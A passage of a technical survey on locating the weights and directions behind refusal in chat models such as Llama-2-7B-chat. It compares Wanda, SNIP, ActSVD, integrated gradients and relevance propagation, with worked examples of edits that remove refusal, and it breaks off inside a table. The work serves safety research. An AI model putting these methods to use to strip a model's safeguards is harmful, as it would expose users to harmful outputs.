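$$\underbrace{\Big|W_{ij}\sum_t \delta_{i,t}\,x_{j,t}\Big|}_{\text{SNIP}} \;\le\; \underbrace{|W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|}_{\text{Wanda}}\cdot\|\delta_i\|.$$

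The gap between the two sides depends on how well the input's pattern over the tokens matches the output gradient's. If $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two lists, then

$$\text{SNIP}_{ij} = \text{Wanda}_{ij}\cdot\|\delta_i\|\cdot|\cos\theta_{ij}|.$$

In the worked row, $\|\delta_i\|$ is 0.42 and the cosines are 0, 1 and 0.71, so the Wanda scores 4.24, 2.83 and 1.00 become SNIP scores of 0, 1.2 and 0.3. A similar bound holds when SNIP is averaged over $n$ refusals: the average is at most $1/n$ times the product of the Wanda score and the norm of the row's output gradients, both computed over all the refusals' tokens together.

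Since $\|\delta_i\|$ is the same for the whole row, Wanda ranks the weights in a row by the largest SNIP score each could have. A weight with a low Wanda score relative to its row must have a low predicted effect on the loss, but one with a high score may have a large effect or none. The bound is also usually loose. If an input and an output gradient vary around zero independently over 100 tokens, their cosine is typically 0.1 or less. Wanda is therefore a better guide for pruning than for localisation.

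### Leaving out the prompt

The inequality holds only if both scores use the same tokens, and in Wei and colleagues' experiments they don't. SNIP's gradient covers the prompt as well as the response. For Wanda, Wei and colleagues compute $\|X_j\|$ over response tokens only, because they want to know what contributes to the response. If an input is active only where the prompt contains the word "fraud", every weight on that input gets a response-only Wanda score of zero, whatever its SNIP score.

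The omission matters because, as Wei and colleagues point out, a model has to recognise a request as harmful before it can refuse it. They also found that much of this recognition can be detected before the model starts responding. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat harmful and harmless instructions and trained a simple classifier on the output of each attention head to tell the two apart. The classifiers for about half of the 1,024 heads were more than 95% accurate, and the least accurate reached 78%. This doesn't show that the heads cause refusal, but weights whose role is to process the prompt are unlikely to get a high response-only score.

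A language model predicts each token from the position before it, so the first word of a refusal comes from the activity at the last prompt token. Response-only masking, if applied literally, drops that position, which arguably determines whether the response begins with "I cannot" or "Sure".

Still, there are good reasons to leave the prompt out. Harmful prompts differ from ordinary ones in subject as well as in harmfulness, so counting their tokens would raise the scores of inputs that are active at any mention of crime or weapons. Attention also carries information forward from the prompt, so an input that marks the request as harmful may well stay active while the model writes its refusal. Response-only Wanda can find weights on such an input, but it will miss the weights that first detected the harm if their inputs were active only in the prompt.

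### A contrast between inputs, not outputs

To find weights that matter more for refusal than for other tasks, researchers compare each weight's score on safety data with its score on utility data. With Wanda, the weight itself drops out of that comparison:

$$\frac{s_{ij}^{\text{safety}}}{s_{ij}^{\text{utility}}} = \frac{|W_{ij}|\,\|X_j^{\text{safety}}\|}{|W_{ij}|\,\|X_j^{\text{utility}}\|} = \frac{\|X_j^{\text{safety}}\|}{\|X_j^{\text{utility}}\|} = \rho_j.$$

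The ratio $\rho_j$ does not depend on the output index $i$, so all the weights in column $j$, which act on input $j$, have the same ratio. In an attention matrix of Llama-2-7B, each column has 4,096 weights.

Two rows can each have a weight of 0.2 on the same input, even though one row's output makes the model more likely to write "I cannot" and the other's affects where it puts commas. Wanda gives the two weights the same score on safety data and the same score on utility data, so comparing the scores doesn't distinguish the weight that supports refusal. Reversing the sign of every weight in the first row would also leave the scores unchanged, although the row's output would then push the model toward complying.

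SNIP can separate these weights, because its ratio includes the output gradients:

$$\frac{\big|\sum_t \delta_{i,t}\,x_{j,t}\big|\ \text{on safety data}}{\big|\sum_t \delta_{i,t}\,x_{j,t}\big|\ \text{on utility data}}.$$

If the loss on refusals responds strongly to output $i$ and the loss on ordinary answers doesn't, the weights in row $i$ tend to have high ratios.

Rows do have some influence on which weights end up in the safety-only set. Each row has its own two thresholds, $\tau_i^{\text{safety}}$ and $\tau_i^{\text{utility}}$, and a weight enters the set if

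$$\frac{\tau_i^{\text{safety}}}{\|X_j^{\text{safety}}\|} \;\le\; |W_{ij}| \;<\; \frac{\tau_i^{\text{utility}}}{\|X_j^{\text{utility}}\|}.$$

This is possible only when column $j$'s ratio $\rho_j$ is greater than $\tau_i^{\text{safety}}/\tau_i^{\text{utility}}$. If it is, whether a weight in that column qualifies in row $i$ depends on the weight's size. The thresholds are based on the sizes of the row's weights and the activity of its inputs, so they don't measure what the row's output does later in the model.

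Adding a term for the output doesn't necessarily help. Yi and Richtárik propose a more general score, $|W_{ij}|\,(\|X_j\| + \|Y_i\|)$, where $Y_i$ is a vector attached to output $i$. Within a row, $\|Y_i\|$ is constant, and the larger it is, the closer the ranking is to ranking by weight size alone. Multiplying the Wanda score by $\|Y_i\|$ instead would leave the ranking within the row unchanged.

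A high $\rho_j$ can still be a useful lead, since an input that is much more active during refusals may well have something to do with refusing. But refusals also contain more apologies, first-person phrasing and words such as "cannot" than helpful answers do, and inputs that track this style will have high ratios even if they play no part in the decision to refuse. In Qi and colleagues' tests, adding noise to Wanda's top-ranked weights weakened refusal almost as much as adding noise to SNIP's, so these weights do have some bearing on refusal. However, the top-ranked weights also include some that serve every task.

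### Very active inputs

In most language models, a few inputs are far more active than the rest, and Sun and colleagues designed Wanda to account for them. They cite earlier work which found that, in models above roughly 6 billion weights, a small set of features had values about 100 times the typical size, and that setting these features to zero badly damaged the model. Wanda protects the weights that act on these features, which is an advantage for pruning.

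Weights on highly active inputs are a problem for localisation because they take up places in the ranking whatever the calibration data are about. Suppose that a row's weights follow a normal distribution, that all but one of its inputs are equally active, and that researchers select the top 1% of weights by score. A weight on an ordinary input must be at least about 2.6 standard deviations from zero to be selected. If the remaining input is ten times as active, the threshold for its weight falls to 0.26 standard deviations, which about 80% of weights exceed. At 100 times the activity, 98% do. The weight on that input would then be selected in nearly every row of the matrix, including rows with no connection to refusal.

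Researchers distinguish two forms of extreme activity. Massive activations are huge values at a few tokens, usually defined as values that exceed 100 and are at least 1,000 times the median. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, found them in 20 of 24 recent models, with peaks from the hundreds in the Qwen3.5 family to about 700,000 in Gemma3-27B-it. Outlier dimensions are extreme across many inputs. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that in several models these dimensions raise the probability of frequent words regardless of context.

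Massive activations depend little on the input text. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) describes some that keep a fixed size in particular dimensions whatever the input tokens. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B the whole vector at the affected token keeps nearly the same size and direction across different tasks. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts an experiment in which setting the values to zero severely damaged a model, while replacing them with their averages did little harm. The model needed these values even though they carried almost no information about the particular text.

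Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues show why Wanda scores such inputs so highly. If an input always has the value $\mu_j$, its weight adds the constant $W_{ij}\mu_j$ to the output, and a fixed bias term could replace the weight exactly. When a bias is allowed, the right measure of the weight's contribution is $|W_{ij}|$ times the input's standard deviation, which is zero for a constant input. Wanda counts the constant part in full. This is correct for ablation, which adds no bias to compensate, but it means a high score can reflect a contribution that is identical for harmful and harmless requests.

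The same paper contains evidence that constant parts are large in practice. When Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues removed 80% of the value-projection weights in Llama-7B, perplexity was 8.4 with Wanda and 690 with the standard-deviation score. The two scores would be the same if the value projection's inputs averaged zero, which the researchers assume of any inputs that have just passed through a normalisation step. But the normalisation in Llama models rescales each token's vector without subtracting a mean, so those averages need not be zero.

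Two features of Wei and colleagues' set-up limit the damage from massive activations. First, these activations often occur at the first token of a text, which belongs to the prompt, so response-only masking excludes it. Second, Llama models normalise the residual stream before the query, key, value, gate and up projections. With 4,096 dimensions, this caps any single value at $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ before a learned rescaling, however large it was in the residual stream. The down projection's inputs are not normalised in this way, and *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds extreme values in them in a few early and late layers. These values occur at first tokens, but also at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops, which occur in any response.

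Weights on inputs that are always active will rank high on both safety and utility data. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that accuracy collapsed when they removed the top safety weights without sparing those that also serve utility. It may also be one reason Li and colleagues found that the weights Wanda selects vary less between safety datasets than those SNIP selects. This consistency could come from features that are active on all text and have nothing to do with safety.

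How much these inputs distort the ranking probably depends on the model. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a model with 1.4 billion weights that lacks the usual outliers, having been trained on a trillion tokens with an optimiser chosen to avoid them. Engineers have also adjusted the score. *BaWA*, a later pruning score, compresses the range of input norms so that outliers count for less. With two of every four consecutive weights removed from Mistral-7B, BaWA gave a perplexity 2.49 lower than Wanda's. *RT-Lynx* (2026) describes another score, RIA, as a way to avoid emptying whole rows or columns. RIA divides each weight by the total size of the weights in its row and in its column, adds the two results, and multiplies by $\|X_j\|^\alpha$. An exponent $\alpha$ below 1 reduces the influence of very active inputs, but the ratio between a weight's safety and utility scores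 becomes $\rho_j^\alpha$, still the same for every weight in the column.

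## Singular value decomposition of a layer's outputs: ActSVD

SNIP and Wanda score weights one at a time, but a layer can carry a signal in a combination of outputs, such as the difference between two of them. Wei and colleagues devised ActSVD to find such combinations. It ranks the directions in a layer's output by their strength while the model writes refusals. Like Wanda, it measures changes in the layer's output and does not use the loss.

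### Splitting outputs into directions

Suppose a layer has two outputs, which equal (4, 2) at one token and (−2, −4) at the next. With one column per token, they form the matrix

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 2 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

$$Z = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

Each $u_k$ is an output direction, with one number per output. The matching $v_k$ has one number per token and describes how strongly each token follows that direction. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the size of the piece. Every $u_k$ and $v_k$ has length one, the output directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the token patterns. For the matrix above, the two pieces are

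$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ 3 & -3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first piece has a singular value of 6. Its two outputs are always equal, so its direction is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The second piece has a singular value of 2, and its direction is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ because its outputs are always equal in size and opposite in sign.

The squared singular values add up to the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which engineers call its energy. Here the energy is 36 + 4 = 40, and the first direction accounts for 90% of it.

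### From outputs to an edited layer

Wei and colleagues run the model on their safety data. For each layer they stack the inputs at the response tokens into a matrix $X$, compute the outputs $Z = WX$, and decompose $Z$. They keep the $r$ output directions with the largest singular values as the columns of a matrix $U$, and replace the layer's weights with

$$\widehat{W} = UU^\top W.$$

Multiplying an output vector by $U^\top$ gives its component along each kept direction, and multiplying the result by $U$ rebuilds the vector from those components, dropping anything along the other directions. To remove a single direction $u$ and keep the rest, researchers use $W - uu^\top W$ instead.

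A typical ActSVD experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat took about half an hour on one GPU, more than twice as long as pruning single weights. Because $X$ covers only response tokens, ActSVD, like response-only Wanda, can miss directions that matter only while the model processes the prompt.

### Why no other matrix of the same rank does better

In linear algebra, the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. Among all matrices of rank $r$ or less, $UU^\top W$ changes the layer's output least on the calibration data, as measured by

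$$\|WX - \widehat{W}X\|_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared changes over all outputs and tokens. Wei and colleagues prove this with the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem. According to the theorem, the matrix of rank $r$ or less that is closest to $Z$ is $UU^\top Z$, and its squared distance from $Z$ is the sum of the squared singular values left out. The proof then takes three steps:

1. If $\widehat{W}$ has rank $r$ or less, so do its outputs $\widehat{W}X$, because multiplying by $X$ can't add output directions.
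2. By the theorem, $\widehat{W}X$ must therefore differ from $WX$ by at least $\sigma_{r+1}^2 + \sigma_{r+2}^2 + \cdots$.
3. The choice $\widehat{W} = UU^\top W$ has rank $r$ or less, because $U$ has only $r$ columns. Its outputs are $UU^\top WX = UU^\top Z$, which is the closest matrix in the theorem, so it reaches the minimum.

The theorem itself has a short explanation. Suppose someone keeps $r$ directions $q_1, \dots, q_r$, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The energy they retain is

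$$\sum_k c_k\,\sigma_k^2, \qquad c_k = \sum_{i=1}^{r} (q_i \cdot u_k)^2 .$$

Each $c_k$ lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to $r$. The weighted sum is largest when the $r$ largest singular values each get a $c_k$ of 1, which means keeping the top $r$ directions of the SVD. In the two-output example with $r = 1$, the smallest possible squared error is 4. Keeping the first output and dropping the second would give an error of 20.

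Because the directions are orthogonal, the squared error from removing several of them is the sum of their individual squared errors. Wanda's scores don't add up this way, because the contributions of two weights in the same row can partly cancel. The proof covers only the size of the change in one layer's output, and its only connection to refusal is the choice of calibration data.

### What a "rank" is

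Wei and colleagues call each component $u_k u_k^\top W$ a "rank", and acknowledge that this slightly abuses the term. Their "top rank" is a layer's strongest output direction, together with the part of the weight matrix that writes to it. *LoX* (2025) uses the same word for components of the change that safety training made to a matrix. It finds these by comparing two versions of the weights, without calibration data, so a result about the top ranks in one sense may not hold in the other.

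A direction generally involves every row of the matrix. The product $u^\top W$ blends all the rows into one, in proportions set by $u$, and the direction writes this blend back to all the outputs. Removing it subtracts

$$u_i \sum_m u_m W_{mj}$$

from the weight $W_{ij}$. This can change every weight slightly without setting any of them to zero. A list of important weights can't represent such a structure, as the next example shows.

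### A strong direction and a relevant one

Suppose the outputs above come from a layer with the weights

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and suppose later blocks make the model refuse when the first output is well above the second.

| | Refusal, token 1 | Refusal, token 2 | Ordinary text, token 1 | Ordinary text, token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | (2, 0) | (0, −2) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
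| Outputs | (4, 2) | (−2, −4) | (3, 3) | (−3, −3) |
| First output minus second | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ has an energy of 36 on both refusals and ordinary text. The direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which carries the refusal signal, has an energy of 4 on refusals and 0 on ordinary text. Yet ActSVD computed on refusals ranks the first direction higher.

Keeping only that top direction changes every weight to 1.5. The outputs on refusals become (3, 3) and (−3, −3), the same as on ordinary text, so the model no longer refuses. This matrix preserves the outputs on refusals more closely than any other matrix of rank 1, but it removes the only part of them that mattered for refusing. Removing the top direction instead changes the outputs to (1, −1) for both tokens, which keeps the refusal signal but removes everything the layer contributed to ordinary text.

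Zeroing individual weights can't make the same edit. The two outputs are equal at both refusal tokens only if the weights in each column are equal, and in this matrix zeroing achieves that only if all four weights are set to zero. Wanda scores also don't show which weights matter more for refusals than for ordinary text. Both inputs have a norm of 2 on refusals and 1.41 on ordinary text, so the ratio of the refusal score to the ordinary-text score is the same for every weight.

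A large singular value shows that a direction carries a lot of the output's energy, but it doesn't show that the model uses that direction to decide whether to refuse. The strongest directions in a layer are probably used for all kinds of text, since removing only the top one from each layer of Llama-2-7B-chat cut accuracy from 0.58 to 0.38, which is about the level of guessing. ActSVD also doesn't subtract the average output before the decomposition. If a layer adds nearly the same large vector at every token, the first direction will point mostly along that vector, even though it carries no information about the request.

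Experiments on compression also show that small singular values can matter. In *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge how similar two sentences are, then applied SVD directly to its weight matrices. They sorted each matrix's singular values into ten groups by size and removed one group at a time. Removing the group with the smallest values hurt performance as much as removing the group with the second-largest values.

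Some methods nevertheless use a direction's energy to measure how much information it carries. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adapts ActSVD to restore refusals in fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. It first standardises each token's output vector, so that tokens with very large outputs don't dominate. It then measures each direction's share $p_k$ of the energy and keeps enough top directions to pass a threshold share of the total entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. With energy shares of 90% and 10%, as in the example, the top direction contributes only 29% of the entropy. This rule keeps more weak directions than a threshold on energy would, but it still ranks directions by energy alone.

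Comparing refusals with ordinary text works better, because only the refusal direction in the example loses its energy on ordinary text. Wei and colleagues make this comparison by projecting the strong utility directions out of the safety directions. But SVD can only produce directions at right angles to each other, and the directions for a model's behaviours need not be at right angles. If refusing raised only the first output, by 1 at each token, the outputs on refusals would be (4, 3) and (−2, −3). About 53% of the refusal signal's energy would lie along the first SVD direction and 47% along the second, so neither could be called the refusal direction.

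### Scaling inputs: ASVD

Two older compression methods resemble ActSVD but decompose a different matrix. *ASVD* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each column of $W$ by the average absolute size of the corresponding input, raised to an adjustable power $\alpha$, so that errors in the weights on larger inputs count for more. It then applies SVD to the scaled matrix, drops the smallest singular values and undoes the scaling. Like ActSVD, ASVD is meant to preserve the layer's output, but it doesn't account for correlations between inputs, so its singular values don't equal the change in output from dropping them. In an example from *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), dropping a singular value of 0.1 changes the output by 1.1, while dropping one of 0.9 changes it by 0.7.

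Wang and colleagues correct this by replacing the scaling with a matrix $S$ that satisfies $SS^\top = XX^\top$ and so includes the correlations. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) gives a short derivation of why this works: the change in the layer's output then equals $\|WS - \widehat{W}S\|_F$, an ordinary distance between two matrices. The result is the same as ActSVD's, because

$$(WS)(WS)^\top = WXX^\top W^\top = (WX)(WX)^\top,$$

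which means that $WS$ and $WX$ have the same output directions and singular values. ActSVD reaches the answer without inverting $S$, so it also works when the calibration data contain too few tokens for $S$ to have an inverse.

Given this equivalence, tests of SVD-LLM also show how well ActSVD's ranking works for compression. After shrinking LLaMA-7B by 20%, Wang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.94 with SVD-LLM, 11.14 with ASVD and 20,061 with SVD on the weights alone, against 5.68 for the original model. Taking the inputs into account clearly makes a large difference. But these results concern which directions a model can lose while still predicting ordinary text, and they don't cover refusals.

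### Weighting by gradients: Fisher-weighted SVD

Fisher-weighted SVD, by Hsu and colleagues, estimates each weight's Fisher information by squaring the gradient of the loss on each example and averaging the squares over the data. Ideally, each weight's error would count in proportion to this estimate, but that problem has no closed-form solution. The method instead sums the estimates in each row of the weight matrix, multiplies the row by the square root of the sum, applies SVD and undoes the multiplication.

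"Row" is misleading here because Hsu and colleagues write a layer as $Z = XW$, so each row holds all the weights on one input. In the notation $y = Wx$, those weights form a column. Wei and colleagues repeat the formula in their comparison with ActSVD, although the rows of their own matrices correspond to outputs.

| Method | Matrix it decomposes | Use of the inputs | Use of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
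| Plain SVD | $W$ | none | none |
| ASVD | $W$ with scaled columns | average size of each input | none |
| ActSVD | $WX$ | all inputs at response tokens | none |
| Fisher-weighted SVD | $W$ with scaled columns | only through the gradients | squared gradients, summed for each input |

Weighting by gradients helped a lot on BERT. When a third of the directions were kept, without retraining, the average score on a set of language tasks fell from 84.1 to 42.9 with plain SVD, but only to 59.4 with Fisher weighting. Hsu and colleagues point out that Fisher weighting did not reconstruct the weights more accurately than plain SVD, so the gain came from putting the errors where they did less harm.

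The advantage didn't carry over to larger models. In the LLaMA-7B test, Fisher-weighted SVD gave a perplexity of 1,727, far worse than ASVD, which doesn't use the loss. A single total per input is a crude summary of how the loss depends on a matrix, and it doesn't capture correlations between inputs or which outputs matter.

### The missing loss-based version

Wei and colleagues did not offer a loss-based version, partly because it is difficult to differentiate through a projection matrix. The columns of $U$ must keep length one and stay at right angles to each other, and an ordinary gradient step breaks both conditions. Wei and colleagues cite *Low-rank lottery tickets* (Schotthöfer, Zangrando and colleagues, 2022), which trains networks whose matrices have low rank throughout. It restricts each change to the tangent space, the set of small moves that preserve the rank, and adds conditions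 so that each move can be written in only one way.

Differentiating the SVD is also unstable. When two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change in the matrix can rotate the corresponding singular vectors by a large angle. *Dobi-SVD* (2025) reports that gradients then explode and that the usual remedies, such as capping their size, don't help. It uses a Taylor expansion to stabilize the gradients in language models.

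A simple loss-based score avoids these problems, because scoring a direction that someone has already chosen doesn't require differentiating a projection. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, then removing direction $u$ changes the loss, to first order, by

$$-u^\top G W^\top u .$$

In the two-output example, suppose the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the outputs is (−0.5, 0.5) at both tokens, so raising the first output relative to the second makes the refusal more probable. The predicted change in loss is 0 for the shared direction and +2 for the refusal direction, the reverse of ActSVD's ranking. At this level of approximation, the best directions are the eigenvectors of the symmetric part of $-GW^\top$ with the largest eigenvalues.

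But such a score would have SNIP's problems, including signed effects that nearly cancel when averaged over the model's own refusals. Taking absolute values for each refusal before averaging would prevent the cancellation but remove the closed form.

In *Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity*, Chekalina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2025) approximate the loss's curvature with two matrices, one for correlations between inputs and one for those between outputs. They use these matrices to weight $W$ on both sides, apply SVD and then undo the weighting. If the output matrix were the identity and the input matrix were $XX^\top$, the result would be ActSVD, so ActSVD in effect assumes that every output matters equally to the loss.

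Chekalina and colleagues tested their method on Llama-2-7B-chat. Its perplexity was 11.1 at 20% compression and 37.8 at 50%, compared with 12.1 and 56.7 for SVD-LLM. Some of the gain may come from compressing sensitive layers less. One limitation is that in some layers, a single pair of matrices leaves a noticeable part of the curvature unexplained. All these tests concerned compression, so it is unknown whether the method would find refusal directions better than ActSVD.

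### What one layer can't show

The same amount of energy can matter much more in one layer than in another. Yuan and colleagues truncated one layer of LLaMA-2-7B at a time and found that perplexity was more sensitive to changes in MLP layers than in attention layers. *LACE-SVD* (2026) therefore sets how far to compress each layer by measuring the effect on the loss. Wei and colleagues instead use one setting for the number of directions throughout the model.

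Small errors also accumulate as they pass through the blocks. *SAES-SVD* (2026) reports that although SVD-LLM makes the smallest possible error in each layer, the similarity between the compressed model's outputs and the original's falls from 0.97 to 0.79 across the layers. ActSVD also guarantees the smallest possible error only within each layer, so its errors can accumulate in the same way.

The more serious problem for locating refusal is that weak signals can add up across layers. Suppose each of 32 blocks adds 0.5 along the same refusal direction in the residual stream. The direction has an energy of only 0.25 per token in each block's output, so it may rank near the bottom in every block. But the contributions add up to 16, an energy of 256. Conversely, two layers can make large contributions that cancel, so a direction ranks high in both but has no effect on the reply. Telling these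 cases apart requires tracing a layer's output through the later blocks to the reply.

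## Attribution aimed at the refusal decision

A gradient captures how a layer's output affects the model's reply through the later blocks, because backpropagation works backwards from the reply. SNIP uses this gradient, but only at each weight's current value, where redundancy can hide the weight's role. It also takes the gradient of a whole refusal text, most of which reflects wording rather than the decision to refuse. Attribution methods, which divide credit for a model's output among its parts, give better estimates than a single gradient. Researchers have also replaced the refusal text with targets closer to that decision.

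### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, starts from a baseline, often zero, and moves every part in a straight line to its actual value. It averages each part's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance the part moved. For a function $F$ of parts $z_j$ with baseline values $z'_j$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (z_j - z'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\big(z' + t(z - z')\big)\,dt .$$

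In the redundant pair from the SNIP section, refusal has strength $R = \min(1, a+b)$ and $a = b = 1$. A fraction $t$ of the way along the path, both weights equal $t$ and $R = \min(1, 2t)$. The gradient for each weight is 1 until $t = 0.5$ and 0 from then on, so its average is 0.5. Each weight moves by 1 over the whole path, so its score is $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. SNIP gives each weight 0 because it uses only the gradient at the end of the path.

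The two scores add up to 1, the full difference in refusal between the baseline and the end of the path. Researchers call this property completeness.

Programs approximate the integral with an average over a few points on the path. Eswar and colleagues use 16 points and a zero baseline, so they need 16 backward passes where SNIP needs one. With a single point at the end of the path, the score is the part's value times its gradient, which for a weight is SNIP with the sign kept. Expected gradients, a variant, picks a random point on the path for each example and gives the same result on average.

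A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that removing $a$ lowers refusal by 0.5. The table compares the redundant pair with two other cases. In the last case, refusal is the plain average of the two weights, so neither backs up the other.

| | SNIP score of $a$ | Integrated gradients score of $a$ | Fall in $R$ without $a$ | Fall in $R$ without $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, a+b)$, with $a = b = 1$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
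| $\min(1, a+b)$, with $a = 2$, $b = 0$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(a+b)/2$, with $a = b = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients gives $a$ the same score in the first and last rows, although removing $a$ alone has no effect in one and halves refusal in the other. The score is a weight's share of the weights' combined effect, so integrated gradients is better suited than SNIP to choosing a set of weights to ablate together, but worse at predicting the effect of a single ablation.

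*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a general version of this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that any attribution method that is both complete and linear can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of its scores for each function. The theorem does not show that such methods usually fail.

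The baseline also affects the result. If all of a model's weights start at zero, much of the path runs through networks that can't produce language, and their gradients may say little about the finished model. Arora and colleagues work with internal activity and use a second prompt as the baseline. A part then scores

$$\big(h(\text{prompt}) - h(\text{second prompt})\big) \times \text{average gradient},$$

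where $h$ is the part's value. A feature with the same huge value on every prompt scores zero, which avoids the trouble that massive activations cause for Wanda. But the score then depends on how the two prompts differ, so the choice of pairs matters a good deal.

### Passing relevance back layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) dates from 2015, when researchers used it to show which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. Like backpropagation, it works from the output to the input in one pass, but it hands back shares of the output's value, called relevance, instead of rates of change. The basic procedure has four steps:

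1. Run the model and store every value it computes.
2. Choose a target, such as the logit of one token, and set its relevance to its value.
3. At each linear layer, divide the relevance of every output among the inputs in proportion to what each contributed.
4. Add up the shares that each input received, and repeat with the layer before.

For a linear layer $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, step 3 and step 4 together give

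$$\mathrm{Rel}(x_j) = \sum_i \frac{W_{ij}x_j}{y_i}\,\mathrm{Rel}(y_i).$$

If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to an output of 4 whose relevance is 1, they receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.5. If the contributions were 6 and −5.9, the output would be only 0.1 and the inputs would receive 60 and −59. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator to keep such near-cancellations from dominating.

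In a linear layer, this rule amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient. If every output's relevance equals its value times its gradient, the $y_i$ in the formula cancels, and every input's relevance also equals its value times its gradient. LRP differs from the gradient at the nonlinear steps, where it follows separate rules, the simplest of which passes the relevance through unchanged. In the redundant pair, the cap turns a sum of 2 into a refusal strength of 1. The gradient there is zero, but LRP assigns the full relevance of 1 to the sum, and $a$ and $b$ receive 0.5 each. This matches the result from integrated gradients but takes one backward pass instead of 16.

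LRP also needs a rule for products, because the MLP in a Llama block multiplies the output of the gate projection by the output of the up projection. Multiplying each factor by its gradient would give both factors the full relevance of the product, so the total would double. A common LRP rule gives each factor half. Attention also multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Eswar and colleagues use AttnLRP, a version of LRP with rules designed for attention.

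After the pass, each output of each layer has a relevance. Each row produces exactly one output, so that output's relevance can serve as the row's score. A positive score means that the row raised the target, and its size estimates how much zeroing the row would lower the target.

LRP's rules are conventions, chosen partly to keep the total relevance constant, and the resulting scores needn't predict the effect of ablation. Integrated gradients and LRP with the pass-through rule agree exactly for a single sum followed by one nonlinear function that maps zero to zero. They can differ in a deep network, and in Eswar and colleagues' refusal experiments they picked mostly different rows.

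### A margin between refusing and complying

Better estimates don't help much if the target is wrong. Instead of the likelihood of a whole refusal text, Eswar and colleagues use the choice of the first word. They take the model's logits at the last position of the prompt and compare two sets of tokens. The set $\mathcal{N}$ contains the first tokens of phrases that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", and $\mathcal{Y}$ contains the first tokens of phrases that open a helpful answer, such as "Sure" or "Absolutely". Each set comes from a list of up to 40 variants. The refusal margin for prompt $x$ is

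$$m(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{N}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{Y}} z_t(x),$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. A positive margin means that the model's most likely refusal opening beats its most likely helpful one.

The paper's algorithm defines the margin using the average logit of each set instead of the largest. The two margins can have opposite signs. If the refusal tokens have logits of 10 and 2 and the compliance tokens have 8 and 7, the margin is +2 with maxima and −1.5 with averages. The maximum reflects what the model is about to write, but its gradient comes from only one token in each set. The average spreads the gradient over all the tokens, including many that the model would never output.

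Either version avoids several of SNIP's problems. The margin's derivative with respect to the logits stays the same size however certain the model is, whereas a likelihood's shrinks toward zero as certainty grows. A part pushes the model toward either refusing or complying, and there is no reason to expect these signed effects to average out to zero, as they nearly do for a likelihood on the model's own refusals. The margin also uses the last prompt position, which response-only masking can drop.

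The margin also has faults. One of the refusal phrases is "I must decline", and its first token is probably "I", which can also open "I'd be happy to help". A high logit for "I" would then count as a sign of refusal even when the model is about to help. The margin also ignores everything after the first token, but a model can apologize and then answer, or open politely and then refuse. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier they use to judge refusals also responds to typical refusal phrasing, so a model that had merely learned to open its replies like refusals could satisfy both the margin and the classifier.

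### Subtracting what harmless prompts also use

Rows that help the model read a prompt affect the margin on every prompt, so many of them would get high relevance scores if the scores came from harmful prompts alone. Eswar and colleagues therefore use 64 pairs of prompts from CAST, a dataset that matches harmful requests with similar harmless ones in five areas: hate, crime, adult content, medicine and law.

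For each prompt they compute the signed relevance $R_i(x)$ of every row $i$ to the margin, using integrated gradients, LRP or an average of the two methods' rankings. They then keep only the negative part, which measures how strongly the row pushes toward compliance, and average it over the harmful and the harmless prompts separately:

$$N_i^{\text{harm}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmful}}\big[\max(-R_i(x),\,0)\big], \qquad N_i^{\text{safe}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{harmless}}\big[\max(-R_i(x),\,0)\big].$$

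Next they convert each average to a percentile rank $r(\cdot)$ within the row's layer, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The final score subtracts the harmless rank and a penalty for rows that the model needs for ordinary language:

$$\text{score}_i = r(N_i^{\text{harm}}) - r(N_i^{\text{safe}}) - \lambda\, r(L_i).$$

Here $L_i$ is the row's importance for predicting the next token of Wikipedia text. Eswar and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 0.8. The following invented rows, with $\lambda = 0.5$, show what each term does.

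| | Harmful rank | Harmless rank | Language rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
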